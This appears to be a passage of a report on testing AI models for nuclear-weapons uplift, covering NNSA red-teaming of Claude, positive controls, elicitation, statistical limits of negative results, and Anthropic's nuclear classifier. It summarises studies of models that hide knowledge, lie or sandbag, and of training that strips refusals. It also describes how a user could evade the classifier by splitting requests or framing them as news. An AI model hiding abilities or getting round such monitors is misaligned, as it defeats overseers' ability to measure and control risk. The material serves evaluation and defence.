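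## What would make a negative result informative

A negative result is informative if a dangerous model would probably have failed the same test. The calculation for Khlaaf's argument showed that the result itself can't establish this, so evaluators need separate evidence of the test's sensitivity. Most methods for getting this evidence are older than AI.

### Positive controls

A laboratory that tests blood for a virus also tests a sample known to contain the virus, called a positive control. If the test doesn't detect the virus in that sample, the laboratory can't trust the day's other negative results. In AI testing, the positive control would be a model that the evaluators know to be dangerous. Anthropic does not mention one in its accounts of the NNSA's tests.

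The NNSA could make a control by fine-tuning an open-weight model on Restricted Data inside the classified environment. One team would choose the secrets and train the model. The red team, which had written its test set without knowing which secrets were chosen, would then question the control and several ordinary models without knowing which was which. The ordinary models are necessary because a red team that flagged everything would also catch the control.

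Suppose the first team plants 40 facts in the control and the red team extracts 28 of them, or 70%. With only 40 facts, the true rate could plausibly be from 55% to 82%. If the rate is 70%, the red team would have a 30% chance of missing the fact in a model that contained one such fact. If the model contained three unrelated facts, the chance of missing all three would be 0.3³, or about 3%.

A test's sensitivity depends on how much the model knows. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a theoretical model of this kind of testing, defines a separate sensitivity for each level of danger. The NNSA would need controls of several strengths, because catching a model that can recite a whole manual is little evidence that the test would catch one that knows two useful details.

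A control contains only the secrets that somebody thought to plant. If the same experts choose the secrets and write the questions, both will have the same gaps, and the control will make the test look better than it is. A control trained on documents also shows mainly whether the test can detect disclosure. To find out whether the test can detect practical help, the NNSA would need a model that is good at the engineering itself, which is much harder to produce.

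The main objection to such a control is probably security. Anyone with access to the finished model could question it about Restricted Data in plain English, so a thief could get advice from it that stolen documents could not give. Need-to-know would also be hard to enforce, since an expert cleared for one part of a weapon could ask about another. The NNSA could train a separate control for each subject and destroy it after use, but it would then have to train new ones for every round of tests.

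Other governments might also find it hard to tell a control from a tool for designing weapons. In his memorandum, Biden asked for safeguards so that others would not mistake chemical and biological tests for "offensive capability development". The problem is smaller for the NNSA because the United States openly designs nuclear weapons.

Other controls would cost less. If the weapons laboratories train their shared AI model on classified weapons data, the NNSA could use it as a control without creating another dangerous model. Testers could also paste a classified document into an ordinary model's instructions, tell it to answer as if the information came from its training, and delete the session afterwards. This would check the questions and the grading, but not whether the red team can draw out information the model only partly retained from training, which is harder. A cleared physicist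 could check the graders alone by writing some correct answers in the model's style and mixing them in with its real answers.

The red team can also practise on harmless secrets. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), researchers trained three families of models to keep secrets, such as the user's gender, and measured how often an auditor uncovered them. Techniques that relied only on conversation and techniques that examined the model's internals could both improve the auditor's success rate. O'Brien and colleagues trained pairs of models, one with biology relevant to weapons and one without. These pairs could serve a similar purpose, because a biology test that gives both models the same score is a poor test. Neither exercise can show whether the NNSA's own questions cover the right subjects, or whether its experts would recognise a nearly correct answer about a weapon.

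### Bringing out the model's best performance

A refusal shows little about what a model can do, so the NNSA would need to test a version without refusal training, like those that developers often give CAISI, NIST's testing centre.

Removing refusals may not be enough, because a model can also withhold information by giving false answers. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studied models that have learned not to discuss certain facts they hold. Asked directly, Qwen3-32B refused only 6% of the time, but 37% of its responses contained lies, which an evaluator who counted only refusals would have missed. It mentioned 45% of the relevant facts, compared with 82% for GPT-4.1 Mini, an uncensored model.

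*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions to test a model's knowledge even when the model would refuse to answer. It compares the probabilities that the model's response would begin with A, B, C or D, and takes the most likely letter as the answer. This method doesn't work for a long conversation about a design problem.

Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI made a more thorough attempt to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with expert staff, good data and computing time worth millions of dollars, who could retrain the model extensively but could not build one like it from scratch.

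They used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. They first rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without noticeably harming its other abilities. They then trained it separately for biology and cyberattacks. For biology, it learned to use a web browser and practised on specialist questions, including laboratory instructions with errors inserted by another model. For cyberattacks, it practised on 264 hacking puzzles.

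In one test on the stages of making a biological weapon, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it beat the experts' score of about 20%, but it still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The retrained model scored one point higher than o3, which OpenAI had already released, on one of the company's own biology tests and lower on the others. The two models performed about equally on tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit.

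The training barely helped with cyberattacks. The model's score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and it completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the "High" danger level in either field. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create a known threat. OpenAI was judging its own product, but the result is more informative than a test of the released model would have been, because OpenAI measured the effect of the refusals and tried to remove it.

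Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's full ability. Their training sets were fairly small and their tools basic, and they did not put back the harmful documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The study's method matters more now than its scores, because it did not cover nuclear weapons and both models have since fallen far behind the best ones.

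Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and adding the browser. The NNSA can remove the refusals on its isolated computers if the developer cooperates. To replace the browser, it would have to load a large technical library for the model to search, or the test would understate what the public version can do.

In his memorandum, Biden told DOE to fine-tune models where appropriate, but what the result means depends on the training material. An outside attacker has only open literature, so fine-tuning on it shows what that attacker could achieve. Rewarding the model for matching classified answers shows what it can learn from someone who already has them. That would make a good positive control, but it would exaggerate the risk from an amateur. A state with its own test data falls somewhere between the outside attacker and someone with the classified answers.

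Evaluators can also test their elicitation methods. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without it. Fine-tuning on a few good examples was often enough to recover it. This may be less reliable when testers can't write good examples, which could happen if the model's hidden ability exceeds their own. The weapons laboratories have an advantage for now, because their experts can demonstrate almost any task in the field.

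Models may also behave differently when they recognise that someone is testing them.

Even very good elicitation leaves some doubt. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* points out that the worst behaviour evaluators find is only a lower limit on the worst a model can do, and that established methods can't estimate the worst case with high confidence.

### What 300 harmless answers show

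Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a fraction *p* of all prompts of a certain kind. If the evaluators draw *n* of these prompts at random, the chance that they see no dangerous answer is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. After 300 independent prompts with no dangerous answer, the evaluators can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%.

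*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without a certain complication may still have a complication rate of up to 6%.

The rule of three assumes that evaluators recognise every dangerous answer. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical studies, recommends that when a study reports no harm, reviewers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If the NNSA's graders recognise only 70% of dangerous answers and find none in 300 prompts, the upper limit on the rate of dangerous answers rises from 1% to about 1.4%. A positive control is one way to estimate the share they recognise.

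The prompts must also be independent. If the 300 prompts are 10 questions with 30 wordings each, and the wording makes little difference, the experts have run something closer to 10 trials. The upper limit would then be about 26%.

Most importantly, the limit covers only the kind of prompt the evaluators sampled. Asking a model three hundred questions about weapon design doesn't test how it answers questions about producing plutonium. Drawing the prompts from real conversations would not solve this, because hardly any users are trying to build a bomb. Those who are will choose their prompts carefully and try again when one fails. If 1% of an attacker's prompts worked, sending 300 would give a 95% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer.

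*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to kinds of failure not yet seen. Its method sets an upper limit on the chance that the next session will reveal a new kind. The limit remains valid even if evaluators check it after every session and stop when they like the answer, a practice that would invalidate the simple rule.

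They tried it on records of AI agents writing software, which contained 538 kinds of failure. Bringing the limit below 10% took an average of 3,045 sessions. The rule of three needs only 30 sessions for a 10% limit, but it applies only when there have been no failures, and the coding agents kept failing in new ways.

The method requires test sessions that resemble real use or differ from it in a known way. A developer of coding tools can meet this condition by sampling its customers' requests. The NNSA would need to know how often covert weapons programmes ask each type of question, which even good intelligence is unlikely to reveal.

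Rare failures are also easy to miss. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared direct sampling with an indirect method of estimating how often fine-tuned models fail. With the same number of labels as the indirect method, direct sampling found no failures for most of the types studied. The indirect estimates were mostly close to the true rates, which the researchers had counted separately. Such a method might help the NNSA, but it would need at least some dangerous answers to work from.

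In the earlier example, a test had to catch about 91% of dangerous models to reduce a 10% chance of danger to 1%. To be 95% confident that its test is this good, the NNSA would have to try it on 32 different positive controls and catch every one. Showing with the same confidence that a test could reduce the chance to 0.1% would take about 330 controls with no misses. The agency could perhaps make 32 by planting different secrets in copies of one model, although the copies would be too similar to count as fully independent.

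### Estimating what two red teams missed

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Evaluators can use the same method with two red teams that test a model separately. Suppose team A finds 20 dangerous answers and team B finds 15, of which 10 are the same. Team B found half of team A's answers, so it probably found about half of all the dangerous answers, which suggests there are about 30 in total. The teams have found 25 between them, so by this estimate they have missed about 5.

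In general, if the teams find *a* and *b* answers and have *c* in common, the estimated total is *a* × *b* / *c*.

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992 to estimate how many faults their inspectors missed, according to the review *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004). The method tends to underestimate that number. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute this to assumptions that software inspections don't fully meet. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

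One likely reason is that some faults are easier to find than others. Both inspectors find the easy ones, so their lists overlap a lot, and the formula then gives a low estimate of how many faults remain. Two teams of American weapons scientists could easily have this problem, because they learned from many of the same people and may overlook the same things.

A positive control would show how large the error is. In the earlier example, the red team found 28 of the 40 planted facts. Suppose a second team finds 24, including 21 of the same ones. The formula gives a total of 28 × 24 / 21, or 32. The teams have found 31 facts between them, so they have missed nine, although the formula implies they have missed only one.

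If neither team finds anything, the formula becomes zero divided by zero and gives no estimate. The overlap method therefore can't be applied directly to a negative result, which is when the NNSA would most want to know what its experts missed.

The agency could instead compare the teams' questions. Before testing, each team would independently list the dangerous tasks it thought a model might help with. If one listed 60 tasks and the other 50, with 40 in common, the estimated total would be 75, of which the teams had listed 70. This bears on Khlaaf's objection because it gives evidence of how comprehensive the questions are, regardless of what the model knows. The estimated total would still probably be too low, and the NNSA could improve it by using four or more teams with different backgrounds, including some people who have never worked on weapons.

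### What a trial with people can show

None of these methods measures uplift directly. For that, evaluators need to compare people who have the model with people who don't.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers turned off. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in.

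The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With only nine successes in total, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The result was therefore compatible with the models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it, so it is weak evidence that they were no help.

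The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than the researchers expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting that increase would require about 400 people in each group.

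Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with the models also got further in 21 of the 22 steps tracked. This suggests a modest benefit, but because the interval includes 1, the models may have made no difference or even slightly reduced the chance of success.

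The trial also shows why a null result may understate what a model can do. The models often gave participants wrong genetic sequences, and 40% of the participants with access to the models never uploaded an image for them to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. More skilled users might have gained more from the same models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Participants in Anthropic's earlier biology trial gained much more from Claude, but they only had to write a plan.

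In a full nuclear equivalent, people without weapons expertise would try to build a nuclear explosive, some with AI and some without. No government could responsibly give them the fissile material, and a success would be a disaster. Biology has a milder version of this problem. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says evaluators can't see whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with AI, so they have to test something related.

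In a study of nuclear weapons risk, participants could solve a problem in civilian reactor physics, machine an ordinary metal part very precisely or find the fault in a broken pump. Each task would measure help with one kind of work. Combining the results would be difficult, because small gains can build up over a long project. If five steps were independent and a model raised the chance of success at each from 50% to 60%, the chance of completing all five would rise from about 3% to 8%. Real steps are not independent, however, and in Hong and colleagues' combined analysis the estimated gain for the whole three-task sequence was 1.3 times, no higher than for a typical single task.

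The NNSA could also repeat the Nth Country Experiment with several groups of physicists, giving AI models to half the groups. The participants would need clearances, and the work would end with a design on paper, as it did in 1967. Few laboratories could spare enough physicists for a statistically useful trial. If the experiment took three years again, the models would be long out of date by the end.

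### How long a result lasts

Hong and colleagues' trial lasted only eight weeks, but OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models during that time, and the researchers added them. When the researchers published their results in February 2026, the models they had tested were at least six months old.

A negative result applies to one version of a model, with the tools it was given and the effort testers made to elicit its abilities. The clearest reason to test again is a change in the weights, from further training or a new model. Adding a search tool, or letting the model run simulations for hours, can also make it more useful to a weapons programme, even if its weights stay the same.

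Events unrelated to the developer can also justify a retest. A researcher may publish a better way to elicit models' abilities, or someone may leak a document that a model with a search tool could find. Intelligence agencies may learn that a foreign programme is stuck on a problem that the test set didn't cover. The NNSA could often deal with these changes by adding a few questions and repeating the automated tests, saving its experts' time for new models and large improvements.

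Continuous testing is impractical, so developers leave a safety margin. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes the usual practice of setting the warning level low enough that a model just below it is still some distance from being dangerous. Developers measure that distance in months or in "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods.

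Suppose experts consider a score of 80% on a nuclear test dangerous, and new models gain about 10 points every six months. A developer that tests every six months should treat 70% as its warning level. This 10-point margin is enough only if progress stays steady, and a single new training method could raise scores by that much at once. The developer also needs the score itself to apply the margin, and a finding of "no concern" doesn't provide it.

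A negative result needs a much larger margin if the developer publishes the model's weights, because it can't take them back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that malicious users can fine-tune an open-weight model for harmful purposes or remove its safeguards. They can also wait for better tools and training methods, so the result has to allow for what people may be able to do with the model several years later. A developer that hosts its model itself can add safeguards or withdraw the model if a later test goes badly. CAISI's 2026 agreements with developers provide for testing both before and after release.

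The test can also get worse. Experts retire, graders become less careful, and questions that were difficult in 2024 may be too easy to tell 2027 models apart. Repeating the positive control in each round would reveal some of this. If the red team extracts 28 of the 40 planted facts from the control one year and only 15 from the same control the next, something is wrong with the testing, and a negative result from the second year deserves less trust.

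## The filter built from the tests

The NNSA's year of questioning Claude also led to a safeguard, a nuclear classifier that Anthropic announced in August 2025. It labels nuclear conversations as concerning or benign, and the company compares it to an email spam filter. The classifier can be useful whether or not the experts found anything when they tested what Claude can do, because it looks for signs of what people are trying to do with Claude.

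### From risk indicators to a classifier

The filter is based on the NNSA's risk indicators, a list of warning signs that the agency shared with Anthropic after its red-teaming. The announcement doesn't include the list or describe how specific it is. Such a list must be difficult to write, because an indicator as broad as "uranium" would flag nuclear engineering students, and one that named an exact figure from a weapon design would reveal that figure. Many of the useful indicators are presumably combinations of subjects that are harmless separately but rarely come up together outside weapons work.

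Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a real-time classifier. A classifier like this usually scores each conversation and flags those above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the concerning conversations but also flags more of the harmless ones.

Anthropic and the NNSA then had to test the classifier without showing each other their most realistic material, because the NNSA's questions were classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic instead used examples from the NNSA to generate synthetic prompts, some meant to be concerning and others benign. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then revised the classifier, and they repeated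 the cycle.

Repeating the cycle probably improved the classifier, but it could also have inflated the final score. If Anthropic used the same prompts in every round, it was correcting the classifier on the prompts later used to score it. Developers usually avoid this by holding back a fresh set of prompts until the end, but the announcement does not mention one.

### The test figures

In preliminary testing, the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and labelled the other 5.2% benign. It flagged none of the benign prompts. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Axios first reported the errors as harmless conversations mistaken for harmful ones, and later corrected its story.

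These percentages imply that about 73% of the prompts were concerning. The classifier labeled every benign prompt correctly, so all its errors were on concerning prompts. It got 5.2% of those wrong, which was 3.8% of the whole set, so the concerning share was 0.038 / 0.052, or about 0.73.

Anthropic has not published the exact number of prompts, so the figures below are only illustrative. If there were 300, about 219 were concerning and 81 were benign. The classifier flagged none of the benign prompts, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/81, or about 3.7%, on the false-positive rate, the share of benign conversations that it flags. With 219 concerning prompts, the detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 97%. These ranges assume that the synthetic prompts resemble real conversations, which is doubtful.

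Anthropic wrote that the result suggested the system "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions as concerning". About 81 benign prompts are too few to support that conclusion. A classifier with a 2% false-positive rate would still have about a one in five chance of getting all 81 right.

The overall accuracy of 96.2% is the least useful of the three figures because it depends on the mix of concerning and benign prompts. A classifier that labeled every prompt concerning would have scored 73% on this set. In real use, where almost every conversation is benign, a classifier that labeled everything benign would score close to 100%.

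### When almost every conversation is harmless

Suppose 1 conversation in 100,000 is concerning, and the classifier flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Out of 10 million conversations, 100 are concerning, and the classifier flags about 95 of them. It also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct.

The table gives the same calculation for other false-positive rates.

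| Share of benign conversations flagged | False flags in 10 million conversations | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 49% |

For half the flags to be correct, the classifier would have to flag no more than about 1 in 100,000 harmless conversations. By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate would take around 300,000 harmless conversations without a single false flag. A few hundred test prompts are far too few, but real traffic could provide enough. Since nearly all real conversations are benign, the classifier's false-positive rate can't be much higher than the share of traffic it flags. Anthropic must know this share, but its announcement does not give it.

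The calculation may be too pessimistic, because most people use Claude for tasks such as spreadsheets and recipes, which a nuclear classifier should rarely flag. Anthropic's benign test prompts were probably about nuclear energy, medicine and policy, so the 3.7% limit applies to harmless conversations about nuclear subjects. If 1 conversation in 1,000 is about a nuclear subject, 10 million conversations include 10,000 of them, 9,900 of which are harmless. If the classifier flagged the full 3.7% of those and no other harmless conversations, it would produce about 370 false flags alongside its 95 correct ones. About a fifth of the flags would be correct, and a small team could easily handle all 465 or so.

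All these inputs are invented. Anthropic says only that nuclear conversations are rare.

### The filter in use

When Anthropic announced the classifier, it was already running it on an unspecified percentage of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. Salem (2025), in *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool*, reported that Anthropic was also developing a way to block concerning conversations, but the announcement describes only monitoring. A filter that only monitors lets the answer through, so its value depends on what Anthropic does afterwards, such as closing the account, and the announcement doesn't cover that step.

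Monitoring part of the traffic can still catch persistent users. Suppose the classifier reads a random tenth of all conversations and detects 94.8% of the concerning ones it reads. It then has a 9.5% chance of flagging any single concerning conversation. If a user has 20 such conversations and each detection is independent, the chance of flagging at least one is about 86%. But if the classifier misses a conversation because the topic isn't on the NNSA's list, it will probably miss the other 19 for the same reason.

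Real conversations were less clear-cut than the synthetic ones. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events, a mistake it had not made in the test. Such false alarms come in clusters, because a single news story can prompt thousands of people to ask similar questions on the same day. A false-positive rate measured in a quiet month could therefore be much too low for a month with a nuclear crisis, when it would be most important not to overwhelm reviewers.

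Anthropic caught these errors with hierarchical summarisation, which reviews several flagged conversations together. With this extra context, the system correctly identified the exchanges as discussions of current events. A second step like this can make up for a low share of correct flags. In the earlier example with 95 correct flags and 10,000 false ones, a review that dismissed 99% of the false flags and kept 95% of the correct ones would leave about 90 correct flags and 100 false ones.

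The review might also dismiss a correct flag if someone presents technical questions as curiosity about the news. It covers only conversations that the classifier has already flagged, so it can't catch one that the classifier missed. A careful user could exploit this by splitting a project into conversations that each look innocent.

Anthropic's own red team was testing the company's systems with deliberately concerning prompts, unaware that the nuclear classifier was running. The classifier flagged their prompts as potentially harmful. This was an unplanned positive control for the filter, and in one respect a better one than the synthetic prompts, because the testers could not have chosen their wording to suit the classifier.

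But the red team had no reason to try to get past the filter either. A spy who has read Anthropic's announcement knows that the filter exists and can look for wording it misses. The announcement also doesn't give the number of prompts the red team sent or the number the filter missed, so the check shows that the filter was working but not how well.

### Topics missing from the list

The test measured how often the classifier agreed with labels that the NNSA had checked, not how much of the real danger it would catch. Anthropic built the classifier from the NNSA's list and wrote the test prompts from NNSA examples that presumably reflected the same list. If a dangerous topic is missing from the list, it is probably missing from the prompts too, and the classifier can score 94.8% without being tested on it.

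Suppose the list covers 80% of the dangerous conversations people might have, and the classifier catches none of the rest. The classifier's true detection rate would be 0.8 × 94.8%, or about 76%. If the list covers only half, the rate would be about 47%, though Anthropic would see the same test score in both cases.

The NNSA probably left some details out of the list so that it could be shared, and those may be the most alarming ones to see in a conversation. The agency could still have covered them with broader indicators, so an omission doesn't necessarily leave a gap in the filter. Only someone who knows both the list and the secrets can judge how large any gaps are.

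The filter could also miss dangerous questions because of the subject it was built around. Anthropic's announcement describes the indicators as signs of nuclear weapons development and does not mention radiological devices, although Salem suggested that the work would also keep people from learning to build a dirty bomb. Someone building one might ask about hospital equipment and ordinary explosives without ever asking about the physics of a nuclear weapon.

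A weapons list might also miss conversations about the security of nuclear sites. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, held workshops with nuclear security experts and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. According to its report *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), the experts considered the worst outcomes to be the theft of material usable in a nuclear device and sabotage of a facility that released radiation. They thought an AI model might help an attacker piece together a site's layout from public documents, plan around its defences, or write messages to deceive its staff.

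A person planning such a theft could talk to Claude for weeks about guards, lorries and employees without mentioning a weapon. The Forum reports that these risks resemble those to critical infrastructure in general, and that it is hard to identify nuclear knowledge that would be harmful apart from an attack on a facility. A useful list of indicators is therefore harder to write for theft than for weapon design. Anthropic may have other safeguards that would catch these conversations, since planning any break-in is suspicious.

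The Forum concludes that the main obstacle for a malicious actor is getting high-quality nuclear material, not knowledge. It suggests that strengthening security at nuclear sites may be a better use of effort than concentrating on AI models. This fits the earlier point that design advice helps a small group less because the group is unlikely to get the material. But the workshops covered only civilian facilities and materials, partly to avoid using classified information about weapons, so they are weak evidence about a state that already has the material and wants help with the design.

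### The case for the filter, and Khlaaf's case against it

The best argument for the filter is that it can work before Claude is dangerous, because a request can reveal what a user is trying to do even if the answer doesn't help them. Anthropic could therefore build and correct the filter before any model could give real help. If it waited for the NNSA to find a dangerous model, it would have to write the list, generate the prompts and learn about false alarms while people were already using that model.

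Running the filter early would also give a rough idea of how many people try to use Claude to help build a bomb. Red-teaming can show the NNSA's experts how Claude answers such people, but not how many there are. Anthropic could count the flagged conversations after reviewing them, and replace the invented base rate with a measured one. The NNSA could also use real attempts to improve its tests, if Anthropic could share them without breaking its promises to users.

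The filter also works on documents that users supply. If an engineer pastes a page of test results into the conversation, a filter that uses a list of technical details might catch it even though those details were never in Claude's training data. The filter doesn't protect against someone who has stolen the model's weights, because that person can run Claude without it on their own computers.

Khlaaf's objection that the filter is moot without secrets in the model applies only to disclosure, so it does not affect most of this argument. Her comments on other claims by AI companies suggest a stronger objection, that outsiders cannot check the filter. In AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she says that Anthropic gave no false-positive rates when it made claims about a model it had kept from public release, and that withholding the model made it harder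 for experts to "independently validate their claims".

Anthropic published a false-positive rate for the nuclear classifier, but measured it on prompts it wrote itself. For real traffic, the company has said only that the classifier "works well" and that it wrongly flagged "certain conversations". Discussing predictions that AI will kill everyone, Khlaaf told CNN in September 2026 that people need to be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim, according to AI Now Institute's *Related Press*. By that standard, "works well" is too vague. A statement that reviewers had confirmed one flag in ten during a given month would be specific enough to test, and publishing it would do little to help a spy avoid the filter.

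Publishing the prompts themselves would be a worse idea because, although other researchers could repeat the test, anyone trying to get round the classifier could practise on them.

### Other developers and later filters

Anthropic hoped that other AI companies would copy the filter, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that those companies could easily implement it. The software is probably the easiest part to copy, but another developer would also need the NNSA to share the indicators and check its labels, and would have to measure false alarms again on its own users, who may ask different things. A developer that publishes its model's weights could run the filter on its own service, but not on the copies that other people download.

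It isn't clear whether any other company has adopted the filter. In an update five months after the announcement, the Frontier Model Forum listed classifiers as one of several possible safeguards, along with removing information from models and restricting what nuclear facilities publish. It described "substantial uncertainty" about which further measures were needed and which industry should provide them. The update does not name another developer that uses a nuclear classifier. This is weak evidence that none does, because a company might keep quiet about such a filter to avoid helping people evade it, and the Forum releases material from its nuclear group only after experts have reviewed it for information that could be misused.

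Anthropic has continued to develop filters for a wider range of dangerous subjects. Its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a newer version of a system that monitors users' messages and the model's answers and blocks harmful content. The system is meant to stop jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's main example of the danger is help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Like the nuclear classifier, the original version learned from synthetic data. Blocking an answer is a stronger safeguard than flagging it for review, but a false alarm then denies a legitimate user the answer. Anthropic may have combined this system with the nuclear classifier or used the NNSA's indicators in both, but their similarity doesn't establish either.

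Anthropic was evidently still working on nuclear misuse in July 2026, when Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm*, reported that the company was recruiting analysts for nuclear as well as chemical and biological harm. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 names chemical and biological weapons, but not nuclear weapons, among the subjects of its safety-policy evaluations. This omission is not evidence that the company dropped the filter, since it had already left nuclear testing to the NNSA.

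The filter could keep running if the government stopped working with Anthropic, but its list would gradually go out of date. Without the NNSA, Anthropic could still reduce false alarms and adjust the threshold. But it could not learn from intelligence reports that a weapons programme had started asking a new kind of question, and it would have nobody with a clearance to check the labels on new prompts. In March 2026, Salem reported on a DOE review of the department's dealings with Anthropic. The review's effect on the partnership is not publicly known.

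## What people without clearance can check

Much of what outsiders don't know about the NNSA's tests is unrelated to weapon design. For example, they don't know whether the experts questioned Claude with its refusals switched off, or how many hours the experts spent.

| Question | What is public | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Which models did the NNSA test? | Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Which later Claude models it tested, and whether it tested any other company's |
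| When? | From April 2024 until at least August 2025 | The dates for each model, and which tests came before release |
| How large was the test set? | NNSA staff questioned the models for a year | The number of prompts, sessions and hours |
| What was the method? | Red-teaming in a secure environment | Whether the models had refusals, search tools or extra training, and whether there was a positive control |
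| What did the experts find? | Nothing specific | The scores, the grading standard and any dangerous answers |
| What changed as a result? | The NNSA wrote its risk indicators, and Anthropic built a classifier from them | Whether any finding affected a model's release |

The roughly 300 prompts mentioned in press reports were for testing the classifier, so they can't be used to estimate the size of the NNSA's own test set.

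Anthropic's announcement of the classifier doesn't mention any model that the company delayed, changed or withheld because of the tests. The NNSA's advice may still have influenced releases, since Anthropic doesn't test its models for nuclear risk itself. But the system card for Claude Opus 4 doesn't give a nuclear risk score that would have stopped the model's release.

### Nuclear risk in other companies' frameworks

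OpenAI and Google DeepMind also publish frameworks for assessing severe risks, and both tend to treat nuclear weapons as part of a wider category. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a single risk tier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, alongside tiers for cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. Its levels for misuse also combine the four kinds of weapon, according to a software vendor's comparison (Future AGI, 2026). The same comparison lists nuclear and radiological risk under its own heading in OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, grouped with subjects such as models that hide their abilities or copy themselves.

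When a company reports on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks as a single category, it is hard to tell what it did about nuclear risk. A developer could test a model thoroughly for biology, ask it nothing about nuclear weapons, and report that the model was below the CBRN threshold. Anthropic's threshold also covers all four risks, but the Opus 4 card at least names the agency that tests for nuclear risk. Any developer could name the agency in one sentence, and could add the date of the test and the version of the model tested.

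### The argument over secrecy

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test questions and the models' answers. A question can reveal what the government knows about a foreign programme, and publishing a dangerous answer would be worse. If the NNSA announced that a named model had correctly explained a particular step in making a weapon, it would confirm that the explanation was right and tell everyone where to get it. The developer could then fix the version it hosts, but not copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

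Outsiders also can't judge whether the test set was comprehensive, because it is secret. Stephenson, of the Federation of American Scientists, has warned that the public must put a lot of trust in whoever decides what goes into a classified list of dangers. Anthropic's engineers must do so too, since they can't see what the NNSA left out. Brundage et al. (2026) make a similar complaint about AI companies, that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether their safety claims are accurate. Government testing is meant to help, and it does give a second opinion on Claude, but outsiders then have to trust the NNSA as well as the company.

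Heidy Khlaaf also worries that this kind of partnership could give largely unregulated companies access to very sensitive nuclear data. There is little public evidence that this has happened, and the two sides designed the risk indicators and synthetic prompts to avoid it. The worry would be more serious if developers employed cleared staff to work on the tests.

Khlaaf's two criticisms are hard to address together if only the developer checks the NNSA's questions. Anthropic can judge the questions better if the NNSA tells it more about them, but then a private company holds more nuclear information. A reviewer who works for neither could see the questions without giving the company more information.

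### Cleared outside reviewers

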